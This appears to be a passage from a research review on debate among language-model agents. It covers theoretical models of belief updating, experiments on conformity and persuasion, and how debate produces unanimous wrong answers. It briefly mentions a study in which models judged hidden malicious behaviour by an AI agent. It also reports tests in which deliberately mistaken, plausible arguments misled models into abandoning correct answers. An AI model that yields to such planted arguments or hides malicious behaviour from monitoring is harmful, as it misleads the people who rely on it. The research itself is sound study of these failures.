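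In the model, exchanging answers before voting can make the five agents' vote less accurate. The theorem doesn't cover this because it is about individual beliefs. If each agent starts with weights 3 and 2 and counts all five answers, its belief is still 0.6 on average, but the probability that the vote is right falls from 0.683 to 0.667. This happens because all five agents have now read the same answers, so a run of wrong ones misleads all of them at once. If the exchange continued to complete agreement with no change in average accuracy, the majority would be right only when every agent was, which is 60% of the time, and the panel would lose the whole gain from voting. Batra and colleagues did find that agents' correctness became much more correlated during debate.

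Voting also has limits, because it amplifies whichever answer agents are more likely to give. Five agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 31.7% of the time. If agents are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, their average accuracy is 60%, but a vote of five is right only 57.7% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win even when each agent is less than 50% likely to choose it. Choi and colleagues prove that the probability of a correct vote approaches 1 as the panel grows, if the correct answer is the most likely one.

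### When agents start with different beliefs

The theorem's condition fails if an agent's peers are, on average, more or less accurate than the agent itself. The same algebra then gives

expected change in belief = *n*/(*S* + *n*) × (peers' average belief − own belief)

Each agent moves toward the others on average, so whether the panel as a whole gains depends on which agents move further. Suppose one agent has weights 8 and 2, for a belief of 0.8 in the correct answer, and another has weights 2 and 3, for a belief of 0.4. Each agent adds both agents' answers to its weights, and on average 1.2 of the two answers are correct. Their expected beliefs become 9.2/12 = 0.767 and 3.2/7 = 0.457, and the average of the two rises from 0.600 to 0.612. The better agent's belief falls by less than the weaker agent's rises because the better agent has the larger total weight.

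If the weaker agent is harder to move, the panel becomes less accurate. With weights of 4 and 1 for the better agent and 4 and 6 for the weaker, the initial beliefs are again 0.8 and 0.4, but the average falls from 0.6 to 0.588. If both agents have the same total weight, the gain and the loss cancel. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that the combined belief of a mixed panel is a martingale if all agents have equal total weights and read one another. Mixing different models therefore does not by itself create a drift toward the truth; the more accurate agents must also be harder to move.

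Identical agents can also violate the condition if each reads only some of the others. In one example by Choi and colleagues, three agents stand in a line and read only themselves and their neighbours. Each starts with a belief of 0.5. If only the agent at one end answers correctly, their beliefs become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, starting from that end. The middle agent's belief is now 0.4, but the average belief of the three agents it reads, including itself, is 0.383, so its expected belief falls slightly in the next round.

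Some evidence fits the distinction between identical and different agents. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had models from three families deliberate about numerical estimates, reviews of research papers, hidden malicious behaviour by an AI agent, and sports forecasts. Deliberation reduced collective error more than pooling independent responses did, but groups of copies of one model did not benefit. But the 80 mixed teams that Ferreira and colleagues tested did slightly better by voting than by deliberating, so having different models on a panel does not guarantee a gain. The model gives a reason to check whether the better members of those teams also held on to their answers more often.

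### What another agent's answer is worth

Adding one for each answer treats the other agents' answers as evidence of how often agents give that answer. An agent could instead treat them as evidence of which answer is correct. If it knows that each of its three peers is right 60% of the time and that they err independently, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Starting again from a belief of 0.6, the agent's belief in the correct answer becomes 0.308, 0.5, 0.692 or 0.835, depending on whether none, one, two or three peers are right. The average, weighted by the probability of each case, is 0.643.

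With the same peers and answers as in the earlier example, the belief now drifts toward the truth. The neutral result therefore comes from the counting rule and is not a general property of Bayesian updating (revising probabilities in light of evidence). But this agent gains only because its trust in the peers is justified. If the peers are right 40% of the time and the agent still assumes 60%, its average belief in the correct answer falls to 0.535.

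Counting every peer's answer equally also leaves out how confident each peer is. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* shows that beliefs drift toward the truth if more confident answers get more weight and confidence is correlated with correctness.

The counting rule also leaves out the content of arguments. A complete derivation and a lucky guess that reach the same answer each add one to its weight. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) therefore adds a term for the agent's own critique of what it has read. For illustration, suppose the agent with weights 3 and 2 reads three answers as before, then distributes one more unit of weight according to its judgement of the arguments. If it gives 0.8 of that unit to the correct answer, its expected belief in that answer rises from 0.6 to (3 + 1.8 + 0.8)/9 = 0.622. If the arguments mislead it and it gives the correct answer only 0.4, its expected belief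 falls to 0.578. Expected beliefs can therefore drift in either direction even when all the agents start with equal beliefs.

Messages can also carry partial results instead of proposed answers. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) considers the task of deciding whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. If agents divide the string among themselves and pass on partial results, they can solve the task with a number of agents proportional to the string's length. If agents with equally short reasoning each work on the whole string and then vote, they need a nearly exponential number to avoid all errors. Communication can therefore solve the task with far fewer agents than voting, but in the usual debate every agent attempts the whole question, so there are no partial results to combine.

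Open-ended writing does not fit the counting model either, because it has no fixed list of answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that a judge's score for a text is not a belief that agents update by counting, so the theorem does not rule out rising quality. Choi and colleagues suggest extending the model by grouping similar texts and counting the groups. This extension would cover agreement between texts, but a text can improve while staying in the same group.

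### A theorem in favour of debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, start from what agents write, including their reasoning. They assume that each response reflects a "latent concept", an underlying interpretation of the question. An agent revises its belief in each concept by considering how probable the question and all the responses would be if that concept were the true one:

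belief in concept ∝ prior belief × P(question | concept) × P(response 1 | concept) × … × P(response *n* | concept)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A response that is twice as probable under the true concept as under a false one doubles the true concept's odds against the false one, while an uninformative response leaves the odds unchanged. One response can therefore outweigh several others, unlike in the counting model.

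Several assumptions give the truth an advantage. The true concept gives agents the best chance of a correct answer, and the question is more probable under it than under any other concept. No agent rules out any concept in advance, and the agents' responses are independent given the concept. Finally, at least one initial response must be more probable under the true concept than under any false one. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) call such a response a "correct seed" in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*.

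Hu and colleagues derive two theorems from these assumptions. The first is that agents are more accurate in the next round if the responses they read include a seed than if they include none. The second is that the panel's answer after debate is more likely to be correct than the initial vote.

The proof of the second theorem relies on accuracy rising in every round when a seed is present, which does not follow from the first theorem. Suppose an agent considers two concepts equally likely after reading the question. It then reads one response, the seed, that doubles the odds of the true concept and two that halve them. The odds become 1 × 2 × ½ × ½ = ½, so its belief in the true concept falls from one half to one third. Had a third misleading response replaced the seed, its belief would have fallen to one ninth. The seed helped, as the first theorem states, but the agent's belief in the true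 concept is still lower than before the exchange.

To compare debate with voting, the proof also assumes that the initial vote is at most slightly more accurate than the average agent. Hu and colleagues describe this difference as negligible for large panels, but it is the gain from voting, and it grows with the size of the panel. For agents that are right 60% of the time, it is 8 points with five voters and about 38 points with 101. Even if accuracy did rise in every round, the proof would show only that debate improves on a typical agent's first answer, not that it improves on the initial vote.

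Debate can still beat the vote in this model when a correct response is much more informative than the wrong ones. Suppose one agent out of five finds a derivation that multiplies the odds of the true concept by 10, and each of the four wrong responses divides them by 1.5. An agent that starts from even odds and reads all five responses ends with a belief of 0.66 in the true concept, although the vote was four to one against it. People hope for this case when they set up a debate, but the counting model excludes it by giving every response the same weight.

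Yoa and colleagues consider the two theories compatible. In their account, debate is neutral when agents are symmetric and corrective when something breaks the symmetry. The simplest way to break it is with a correct seed. But a correct answer helps only if it has more influence than a wrong one would. Among five agents that are each right 60% of the time, at least one is right in 99% of panels, yet the counting model still produces no gain.

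Repetition is another problem for the latent-concept model. After the first exchange, agents have read one another's work, so their responses are no longer independent, a limitation that Hu and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that keeps multiplying the odds therefore counts the same evidence repeatedly. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same formula to explain how a panel can entrench a shared misconception, since every repeated answer adds to the apparent evidence for the concept behind it.

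### What to look for in a debate

The two theories lead to different expectations for the same measurements:

| | Counting model, identical agents | Latent-concept theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial and harmful revisions | Equally common on average | More beneficial ones |
| Individual accuracy | No trend | Rises in every round |
| Panel accuracy | No gain expected over the initial vote | Higher than the initial vote |

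A panel in which every agent simply adopts the majority's answer fits neither column. In the example with five agents, individual accuracy would rise from 60% to 68.3%, while panel accuracy would stay at 68.3%. A rise in individual accuracy is therefore not enough to show that agents recognised better arguments.

In the counting model, a lone dissenter in a panel of five has the same influence on the other four agents whether it is right or wrong. But when most majorities are right, debate can be more accurate than a majority vote only if dissenters win over the others much more often when they are right than when they are wrong.

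Choi and colleagues tested their prediction by tracking the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds, and describe the results as "essentially flat". For the Qwen2.5-7B agents, that is true of four of the seven tests. On the other three, accuracy fell by between four and nine points, with the largest drop in formal logic, from 49.4% to 40.5%. The record also omits the change from agents' solo answers to the first recorded debate round. Single agents solved 81% of the arithmetic problems, but agents in that round solved only 54%. A martingale has no downward trend, so the model underestimates the harm from debate on these tasks. In Batra and colleagues' reflection control, Llama agents also became less accurate when they reconsidered their answers alone.

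Flat averages are also weaker evidence than they seem, because agents could drift toward the truth on easy questions and away from it on hard ones, and an average over the whole test would hide both trends. Researchers could detect these trends by repeating the same round many times from the same set of answers and reporting the results for each question. Choi and colleagues repeated rounds five times on the formal logic test and found changes of at most about two points, but they again averaged over the questions.

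Hu and colleagues' experiments give mixed support to their theorem. They compared debate among seven copies of a model with a vote of seven in 22 combinations of model and test. Debate scored higher in 15, the vote in six, and one was a tie. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with debate on all six of its tests, by up to 4.1 points, while Llama 3.1 8B did 7.8 points worse with debate on a set of sports questions. Most differences were small relative to the reported uncertainty, and debate could add up to ten rounds of model calls to the single round used for the vote.

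On JudgeBench, a test in which models choose the better of two responses, panels initially varied widely in how many of their seven agents were correct. By the second round, most panels were either all right or all wrong. Some panels that began with correct answers thus ended with none, which would not happen if accuracy rose in every round wherever one agent had started with sound reasoning. This split can occur even if belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its current value. For example, agents who start with a belief of 0.6 could end up unanimously right in 60% of debates and unanimously wrong in 40%, leaving the average at 0.6.

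## What makes a model change its answer: second thoughts, conformity and argument

An agent may change its answer during a debate because it is prompted to think again, because it sees its peers' answers, or because it reads their reasons. The counting model in the previous section includes only the peers' answers, while the latent-concept model also includes their reasons. Hao and colleagues designed an experiment that separates the three causes.

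### Three prompts from one starting point

Five copies of GPT-4o first answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions independently. They disagreed on 1,048, and complete records exist for 1,040 of those. Counting each copy's answer to each question separately gives 5,200 cases.

Each agent then answered each of these questions again under three conditions. In the reflection control, the prompt contained the question and the agent's round-0 answer. In the answers-only condition, it also contained the four peers' answers, and in the full-reasoning condition, it also contained both their answers and their reasoning. All three prompts ended with the same request to reconsider, and none mentioned a majority or asked for consensus. The conditions ran in parallel, so an agent's response in one could not influence its response in another.

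The agent changed its answer in the reflection control in 1,923 of 5,200 cases (36.98%) and was stable in the other 3,277. In 960 of these stable cases (29.3%), it switched to a peer's answer in the answers-only condition, which is conformity as defined here. In another 487, it kept its answer in both the reflection control and the answers-only condition, and adopted a peer's answer only when it could read the peers' reasoning. It never changed its answer in 1,687 cases, and the remaining 143 fit none of these descriptions.

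Peers would seem far more influential without the reflection control, in which agents reconsider their answers alone. Agents changed 2,436 answers after seeing their peers' choices, but in 1,342 of those cases they also changed their answer in the control. Only 960 of the 2,436 changes (39%) count as conformity.

Even 29.3% may overestimate the peers' effect, because each agent went through the reflection control only once. GPT-4o's answers vary even at the setting meant to make them most repeatable. On GPQA Diamond, two identical first-round requests produced different answers 22.4% of the time. Some of the "stable" agents would therefore have changed their answers in a second reflection run, and a few would have switched to a peer's answer by chance.

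The same counts suggest that this error is limited, because instability is concentrated in particular cases. Agents that had changed their answers under reflection also changed them in the answers-only condition 70% of the time, compared with 33% for the stable agents, and that 33% includes any changes caused by seeing peers' answers. A second reflection run would show how often stable agents switch to a peer's answer without seeing it.

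### Which changes improved the answers

| Condition in which the agent first changed | Cases | Beneficial | Harmful | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Reading peers' reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Reconsidering alone produced a net gain of 275 correct answers, and conformity produced a net gain of 54. Among agents that changed only after reading their peers' reasoning, harmful revisions outnumbered beneficial ones by 20. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the arguments clearly did not make these agents more accurate overall. More than a third of all the changes in the table replaced one wrong answer with another.

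Hao and colleagues selected questions on which the panel disagreed, and the agents usually answered them wrongly. Individual accuracy rose from 36.88% in round 0 to 42.17% after the agents reconsidered alone, 44.48% after they saw their peers' answers and 45.87% after they read their peers' reasoning. Reconsidering alone therefore added 5.3 percentage points, seeing peers' answers 2.3 and reading their reasoning 1.4.

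Despite this last gain, the table shows more harmful than beneficial revisions after agents read their peers' reasoning, because its last row covers only agents that had kept their answers in both other conditions. The full-reasoning condition produced 72 more correct answers than the answers-only condition, although that group lost 20. The other agents must therefore have gained about 92, and nearly all of those gains came from agents that had also changed their answer in at least one other condition. Peers' reasoning thus appears to have helped mostly by moving unsettled agents toward better answers. It did slightly more harm than good when it changed answers that agents had kept in both other conditions.

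### Better individual answers, same majority

Full debate made individual agents more accurate than reflection did, but panel accuracy over all 4,900 questions was 77.35% in both conditions. The initial vote was 76.22% accurate, and the vote after agents saw only their peers' answers was 77.18% accurate.

Part of the explanation is that these percentages are calculated from different totals. The individual figures cover only the contested questions, on which full debate produced 192 more correct answers than reflection. Out of all 24,500 answers from the five agents, including the unanimous ones, those 192 are a gain of 0.8 percentage points.

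The rest depends on how the correct answers are distributed. Extra correct answers don't help the vote when the majority is already right, and here peer reasoning corrected as many majority answers as it made wrong.

Reflection and full debate produced the same measured panel accuracy, but reflection used fewer tokens. It averaged 4,469 tokens per question, compared with 3,500 for the initial vote and 7,019 for debate, 57% more than reflection. Reflection corrected 130 wrong majorities from the initial vote and spoiled 75 correct ones. The difference in accuracy between debate and reflection has a margin of error of about 0.6 points in either direction, so debate could still be slightly better or worse. The agents were all copies of GPT-4o and exchanged messages only once, so the result may not hold for mixed panels or longer debates.

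### How often models change without peers

Hao and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus. They published the number of cases in each category, so readers can calculate each model's conformity rate.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested questions analysed, out of 4,900 | 141 | 1,040 | 337 |
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 11.91% | 36.98% | 74.07% |
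| Stable agents that adopted a peer's answer | 21.9% | 29.3% | 38.7% |

How much answers change in a debate can therefore depend heavily on which model is on the panel, even before peers influence it. The comparison isn't exact, because each model was tested on the questions where its own copies disagreed, and those sets differ in size and probably in difficulty.

Qwen3-Plus changed fewer answers after seeing its peers' choices (47.83%) than when it reconsidered alone (74.07%). Hao and colleagues suggest that this model is so unstable when asked to reconsider that seeing its peers' answers limits its variation. Someone who saw only the debate results might attribute all the changes to the peers, even though seeing the peers' answers reduced the number of changes.

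The experiment's settings also affect the two kinds of change differently. On GPQA Diamond, making GPT-4o's word choices more random raised the share of answers that changed under reflection from 39% to 47%, while the conformity rate stayed between 26% and 29%. When the number of agents varied from 3 to 11, rather than staying at five, conformity ranged from 21% to 33% without a steady trend. How often a model changes its answer on reflection is therefore a poor guide to how readily it follows others.

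### Wrong answers with reasons attached

In an ordinary debate, peers give different answers and arguments of varying quality, so it is hard to tell what made an agent switch. Hao and colleagues therefore held the peer's answer fixed and varied the argument. They presented a model with a correct answer as its own earlier choice, then showed it a message from one peer with a wrong answer. The message gave either the wrong answer alone or the answer with one of three additions: an assertion that it was correct, empty text that could fit any question (such as that the option suited the overall context), or a plausible but mistaken argument about the question, written by GPT-5.4.

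| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare wrong answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With an assertion | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With empty text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With a mistaken argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The figures are the share of 500 cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer. All three models adopted it more often when the message contained a mistaken argument about the question than when it contained empty text. Compared with a simple assertion, empty text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely, and it made almost no difference to Qwen3-Plus. In a repeat with new calls on 145 cases, empty text had little effect on GPT-4o, but the mistaken argument still increased adoption by 22 points over empty text. The clearest conclusion is that an argument about the specific question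 influences the models even when it is wrong. Some of that influence may come from length, because the mistaken arguments were about 100 tokens longer than the empty text.

Hao and colleagues chose the 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had appeared to abandon a correct answer after reading its peers, so the high rates for GPT-4o do not describe ordinary debates. In 193 of the cases, the wrong answer attributed to the peer was GPT-4o's own answer from round 0, so adopting it meant returning to an earlier choice. This does not by itself explain the high rates, since GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in only 8.2% of cases in a similar run without a peer.

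The same model was much harder to mislead on questions chosen less selectively. In 14,055 cases that both GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had answered correctly, each model saw three anonymous peers support a wrong answer and one support the right answer, all without giving reasons. GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer in 5.05% of these cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.91%. Questions that both models answer correctly are probably easier than average, so the typical rate may lie between these figures and those in the table.

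### When the new answer appears

An agent in a debate usually writes out its reasoning before it gives a revised answer. Batra and colleagues used three open-weight models to test whether this reasoning causes the change. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, removed everything the agent had written, and added the phrase that introduces a final answer. They then recorded which option the model rated most probable after reading its peers' messages but before writing any reasoning of its own.

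| Share of changed answers that matched this early choice | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading peers | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| After reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

In the debate, about half to two thirds of the new answers were already the most probable option before the agent began its response. Batra and colleagues conclude that the reasoning in many debate responses seems to elaborate a decision the model has already made.

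Experiments on the models' internal workings also indicate that models take up most of their peers' influence before reaching the position where the answer appears. Models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of a text. When Batra and colleagues stopped all later text from drawing on the peers' messages, the influence disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell by 80% in Qwen, which also carries information forward in another way. When they blocked only the answer position, most of the influence remained.

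Comparing debate with reflection is not straightforward, because an agent that changes its answer in a debate often moves to a peer's answer, which is already in its prompt, while an agent that changes under reflection has to arrive at an answer that the prompt does not propose. A model that must answer at once is more likely to choose an option that someone has just proposed, so early matches should be more common in debate for that reason alone.

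Two further tests with Qwen complicate the comparison. When the researchers inserted neutral filler before the forced answer, the result hardly changed. When they inserted reasoning about a different question, the gap between debate and reflection shrank from 43 points to 4.6. They took this as evidence that unrelated reasoning does not preserve the effect. But the gap narrowed mostly because the reflection rate more than doubled, from 22.3% to 48.0%, while the debate rate fell only from 65.4% to 52.6%.

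One possible explanation is that the unrelated text reduced the influence of the agent's previous answer and let the model answer afresh. If so, many changes under reflection also need no relevant written reasoning, and early commitment is less specific to debate than the main comparison suggests. The finding about debate would still hold, because more than half of the new answers still appeared without any relevant reasoning from the agent.

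Written reasoning can still affect whether an agent follows its peers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), asking models to reason before answering cut their conformity to a wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) offers the explanation that without reasoning, a model has only its own answer and its peers' answers to go on, while a derivation gives it something to check them against.

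The main figures from Batra and colleagues could leave out this benefit because they include only answers that changed. They exclude cases where an agent first leans toward a peer's answer and then reasons its way back. In a sample of unchanged answers, the early choice differed from the final answer only 1% to 3% of the time. Even at that rate, such reversals could prevent many errors if unchanged answers are much more common than changed ones.

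### Answers, reasons and labels

Batra and colleagues also measured which parts of a peer's message have the most influence. When an agent and a peer disagreed, they calculated the ratio between the probabilities of the peer's answer and the agent's own previous answer. They compared this ratio when the agent saw only its peers' answers, only their reasoning, or both.

For Qwen, the answers alone multiplied the ratio by about 1.8, the reasoning alone by 3.7 and the full messages by 7. On a logarithmic scale, where such effects add up, reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined influence. Gemma was far easier to sway, with full messages multiplying the ratio by nearly 190, and reasoning accounted for 60% of the combined influence. On questions about values, reasoning's share was 66% to 70% in all three models.

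These shares probably overstate the effect of argument. The researchers created the reasoning-only message by removing the line that stated the final answer. But an argument usually makes its conclusion clear, so an agent could often still tell which answer the peer had chosen.

Batra and colleagues measure the effects of answers and reasoning separately, while Hao and colleagues assign an agent to the reasoning group only if answers alone had failed to move it. This difference may make their results seem inconsistent. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, 960 agents switched after seeing only answers and 487 needed the reasoning, but the 960 counted as conforming include any that reasoning alone would also have moved. The agents in Batra and colleagues' study also had two peers instead of four, which leaves less room for a large majority to form against them.

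The label on a message matters as well as its content. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on an agent's own previous response and a peer's response without altering the text. In another experiment, they described the peer as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The table shows how much each change multiplied the ratio in favour of the message's answer:

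| Change of label | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own response instead of a peer's | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Strong instead of poor track record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Professor instead of member of the public | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Moving a response within the prompt changed the ratio by only 2% to 3%, so the authorship effect does not come from the order of the messages. Track record had more influence than status in every model. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

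A record of success on similar questions is a sensible reason to trust an answer, if the record is described accurately. It is harder to justify an agent trusting an answer because it wrote it, since the argument is the same whoever wrote it. Favouring its own text may keep an agent from following a mistaken peer, but it will also keep it from accepting a correction.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, conformity also depended on who the peers were. Models that answered without reasoning conformed more to a wrong majority from their own group than to one with no stated group (16.7% against 13.3%). When they reasoned first, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance (8.1% against 6.7%).

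### Whether to call it persuasion

In everyday use, one person persuades another by offering reasons that the other accepts. Several findings support using the word "persuade" for models too, because they show that the content of a message affects its influence. Batra and colleagues found that peers' reasoning had more influence than their bare answers, and Hao and colleagues found that arguments about the specific question had more influence than empty text.

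A model processes a peer's argument as it reads, so it could in principle assess the argument before it writes anything. People, too, can find an argument convincing before they can explain why. Early read-outs of the new answer therefore can't show whether the model evaluated the argument while reading it, but they do show that the explanation an agent writes afterwards is poor evidence of what changed its answer.

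A stronger objection is that many agents switched without reading any argument. In the experiment with five copies of GPT-4o, about twice as many stable agents switched after seeing the others' answers without reasons as switched only after reading the reasons. Hao and colleagues compare their design with a distinction that the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew in 1955 between going along with others to fit in and treating their answers as information. Four independent answers are evidence, so an agent that adopts the most common one may be acting reasonably rather than yielding to social pressure.

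Models may conform even without a peer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) presents the same answer with and without an explicit speaker and attributes most of the apparent conformity to the answer itself. If that is right, much of what researchers describe as deference to peers is a general tendency to repeat whatever answer appears in the prompt.

A more serious doubt is whether agents accepted arguments because they were sound. Of the changes that reasoning alone brought about, 166 were harmful and 146 beneficial. This is partly because about half of the stable agents with a wrong answer had no peer with the correct one, so they could not have adopted it. Still, mistaken arguments written to sound plausible misled all three models. Agents were especially likely to switch when they alone had the correct answer. In 98 such cases, GPT-4o adopted a peer's answer 68.4% of the time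 when it saw only answers and 95.9% of the time when it also read reasons.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for traces of the original view inside models that give in to a majority. Persuasion might weaken the premise behind an agent's earlier answer, while outward compliance could leave it intact. The study compared how strongly this premise showed up in the internal activity of agents that had given in and agents whose peers had agreed with them. For Llama, which gave in 90% of the time, the signal was only 0.06 times as strong in agents that had given in. For Qwen3.5-4B, which gave in 8% of the time, it was 1.35 times as strong.

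The two models in between did not follow a consistent order, and the comparison used different questions for the two groups. In Llama and one other model, merely mentioning an alternative premise weakened the signal about as much as giving in did, although the answer did not change, so a weak signal is not evidence that the agent has been convinced.

"Persuasion" is a reasonable term if it means only that a message's content changed the answer, without implying that the agent checked the argument and found it sound. The experiments show that agents respond to arguments, but give little sign that they reliably tell good ones from bad. A more direct test would give agents correct and incorrect arguments of equal length and style, and measure how much more often they accept the correct ones.

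### Opinions with no correct answer

Questions of opinion have no verifiably correct answer, so an argument cannot win by leading to one. After every reply, Qian recorded which survey option each panel member chose and how strongly it said it agreed with its peer. In two-member debates, members switched options in only 4.1% to 5.2% of sampled turns. The models reasoned before they replied, and they included GPT-5.6, which is much newer than the GPT-4o used in the earlier experiment.

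These rates are not directly comparable with the 37% to 51% that Hao and colleagues found for GPT-4o, because Hao and colleagues studied only questions on which the agents disagreed, while Qian also included questions on which the members agreed. In many of the turns in Qian's study, the peer had just expressed strong agreement, which gave the other member little reason to change. After a peer had pushed back, members switched options in roughly a fifth of turns in panels from one model or model family, and in about a ninth in panels from different families.

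Those switches were concentrated in cases where the member openly conceded to a peer. When a member declared strong agreement with a peer's objection, it switched options every time in the panels from one model or family, and 55% of the time in the mixed panels. Each of these figures is based on 20 cases or fewer. When the member disagreed with the objection, it switched in at most 3.1% of cases. Qian describes one concession in which the peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the member's own reasoning had missed. This is closer to persuasion in the usual sense than a change after seeing an answer without reasons.

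Models also seemed less likely to change an opinion once they had stated it. Qian measured the probability that two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, assigned to the option they had chosen. Between seeing only the question and seeing a discussion that contained the model's own answer, this probability rose from 45.9% to 93.0% for Qwen and from 77.7% to 98.7% for Inkling. It changed little on average in later turns, even after a peer objected. This fits the authorship effect that Batra and colleagues found, since in both cases a model gives extra weight to text that appears as its own.

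The reasons behind an opinion were easier to shift than the opinion itself. Qian had the two models read either the peer's latest argument or neutral filler of similar length, then asked how far they agreed with the position they had written earlier. Qwen's most likely rating was "mostly agree" instead of "completely agree" in 46 of 55 cases after a peer had pushed back, but in only 1 of 87 after a peer had strongly agreed. Inkling's rating hardly changed. Because the filler controls for the effect of added text, Qwen's drop is good evidence that the argument itself weakened its endorsement, even though its choice usually stayed the same.

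Finally, Qian tested whether stronger opposition would change more opinions. In 300 exchanges between members from different model families, Qian privately instructed one member to argue against the other's central conclusion. The other member's replies became much more critical, with the share expressing qualified disagreement rising from 25.7% to 76.0%. But that member changed its chosen option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

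Qian attributes this stability to the members answering the same prompt from much the same knowledge, so that they rarely raise considerations that are new to each other. As a remedy, Qian proposes giving them different information or tools, so that their messages contain something the others lack, but did not test this.

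## Agreement on wrong answers and the loss of independent judgement

Agreement between agents is evidence for an answer only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose three agents each choose the right one of two options 80% of the time, with independent errors. They are all right on 51.2% of questions and all wrong on 0.8%, so a unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time. When they split 2–1, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Knowing whether the panel was unanimous therefore gives a good idea of how far to trust its answer.

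If every lone dissenter joins the majority, the panel's answers do not change and its accuracy stays at 89.6%. But wrong unanimity, the share of questions on which all agents end with the same wrong answer, rises from 0.8% to 10.4%. Because the panel is now unanimous on every question, splits no longer show which answers are doubtful.

### Effective voters

Batra and colleagues measure this loss as a fall in the number of "effective voters". They score each agent as right or wrong on each question and estimate the correlation *ρ* between the scores of agents on the same panel. For three agents,

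effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If one agent's score has variance *v*, the average of *k* independent scores has variance *v*/*k*. The average of three correlated scores has variance *v*(1 + 2*ρ*)/3, because shared errors don't cancel out. The two variances are equal when *k* = 3/(1 + 2*ρ*).

| Correlation of correctness | Effective voters |
|---|---|
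| 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 |

Agents can be correlated without communicating, since they tend to succeed together on easy questions and fail together on hard ones. The effect of debate on correlation is therefore the difference between the debate condition and the reflection control. A panel with few effective voters can still be accurate. In the example above, the panel has only one effective voter after the dissenters join the majority, but each agent's accuracy rises from 80% to 89.6%.

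### Slightly better answers, more unanimous errors

Batra and colleagues applied these measures to their three models:

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| *All questions with a reference answer, three rounds* | | | |
| Panel accuracy, debate minus initial vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity, debate minus reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
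| *Questions with initial disagreement, twelve rounds* | | | |
| Effective voters after debate | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Effective voters after reflection | 2.10 | 1.70 | 1.77 |

Llama's gain in accuracy is too small to distinguish from chance. The first two rows exclude questions with numerical answers and questions where any agent gave an unreadable answer. Unreadable answers were most common in round 0, and counting them as errors would have made debate look about three points better than the initial vote. On some of the moral and safety questions, "correct" means matching a reference judgement or an expected behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request.

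Qwen's panels agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 9.8% of questions after debate and 6.6% after reflection. For Llama, the figures were 19.2% and 11.8%. After debate, Qwen's panels gave a wrong majority answer on 10.8% of questions, so about nine in ten of their errors were unanimous. For Llama, the share was 86%. A user who checked only the answers on which the agents still disagreed would have missed most of the panels' errors.

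Llama did worst on the knowledge questions. Its accuracy there fell from 75.7% in the initial vote to 71.6% after debate. Its rate of wrong unanimity after debate was 22.9%, about twice the 11.0% after reflection.

In the twelve-round experiment, 94% to 99% of panels that initially disagreed were unanimous after debate, compared with 35% to 37% after reflection. The effective-voter figures correspond to correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 after debate and 0.21 to 0.38 after reflection. Most of the change came in the first three rounds, which left the debating panels with only 1.15 to 1.33 effective voters.

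### What happens to a wrong majority

When the initial majority was wrong, debate among copies of Qwen or Llama ended in unanimous agreement on the majority's answer 76% of the time. Under reflection, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama. Peers therefore account for 22 of the 76 percentage points for Qwen and 33 for Llama. The rest would have happened without them, partly because some panels were unanimously wrong from the start.

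Panels that agreed on a wrong answer had seldom abandoned a correct majority to reach it. Among the Llama panels that began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, the final answer matched the original majority's in 80% of the wrong outcomes and 64% of the right ones. For Qwen and Gemma, the two shares were nearly equal, ranging from 76% to 84%.

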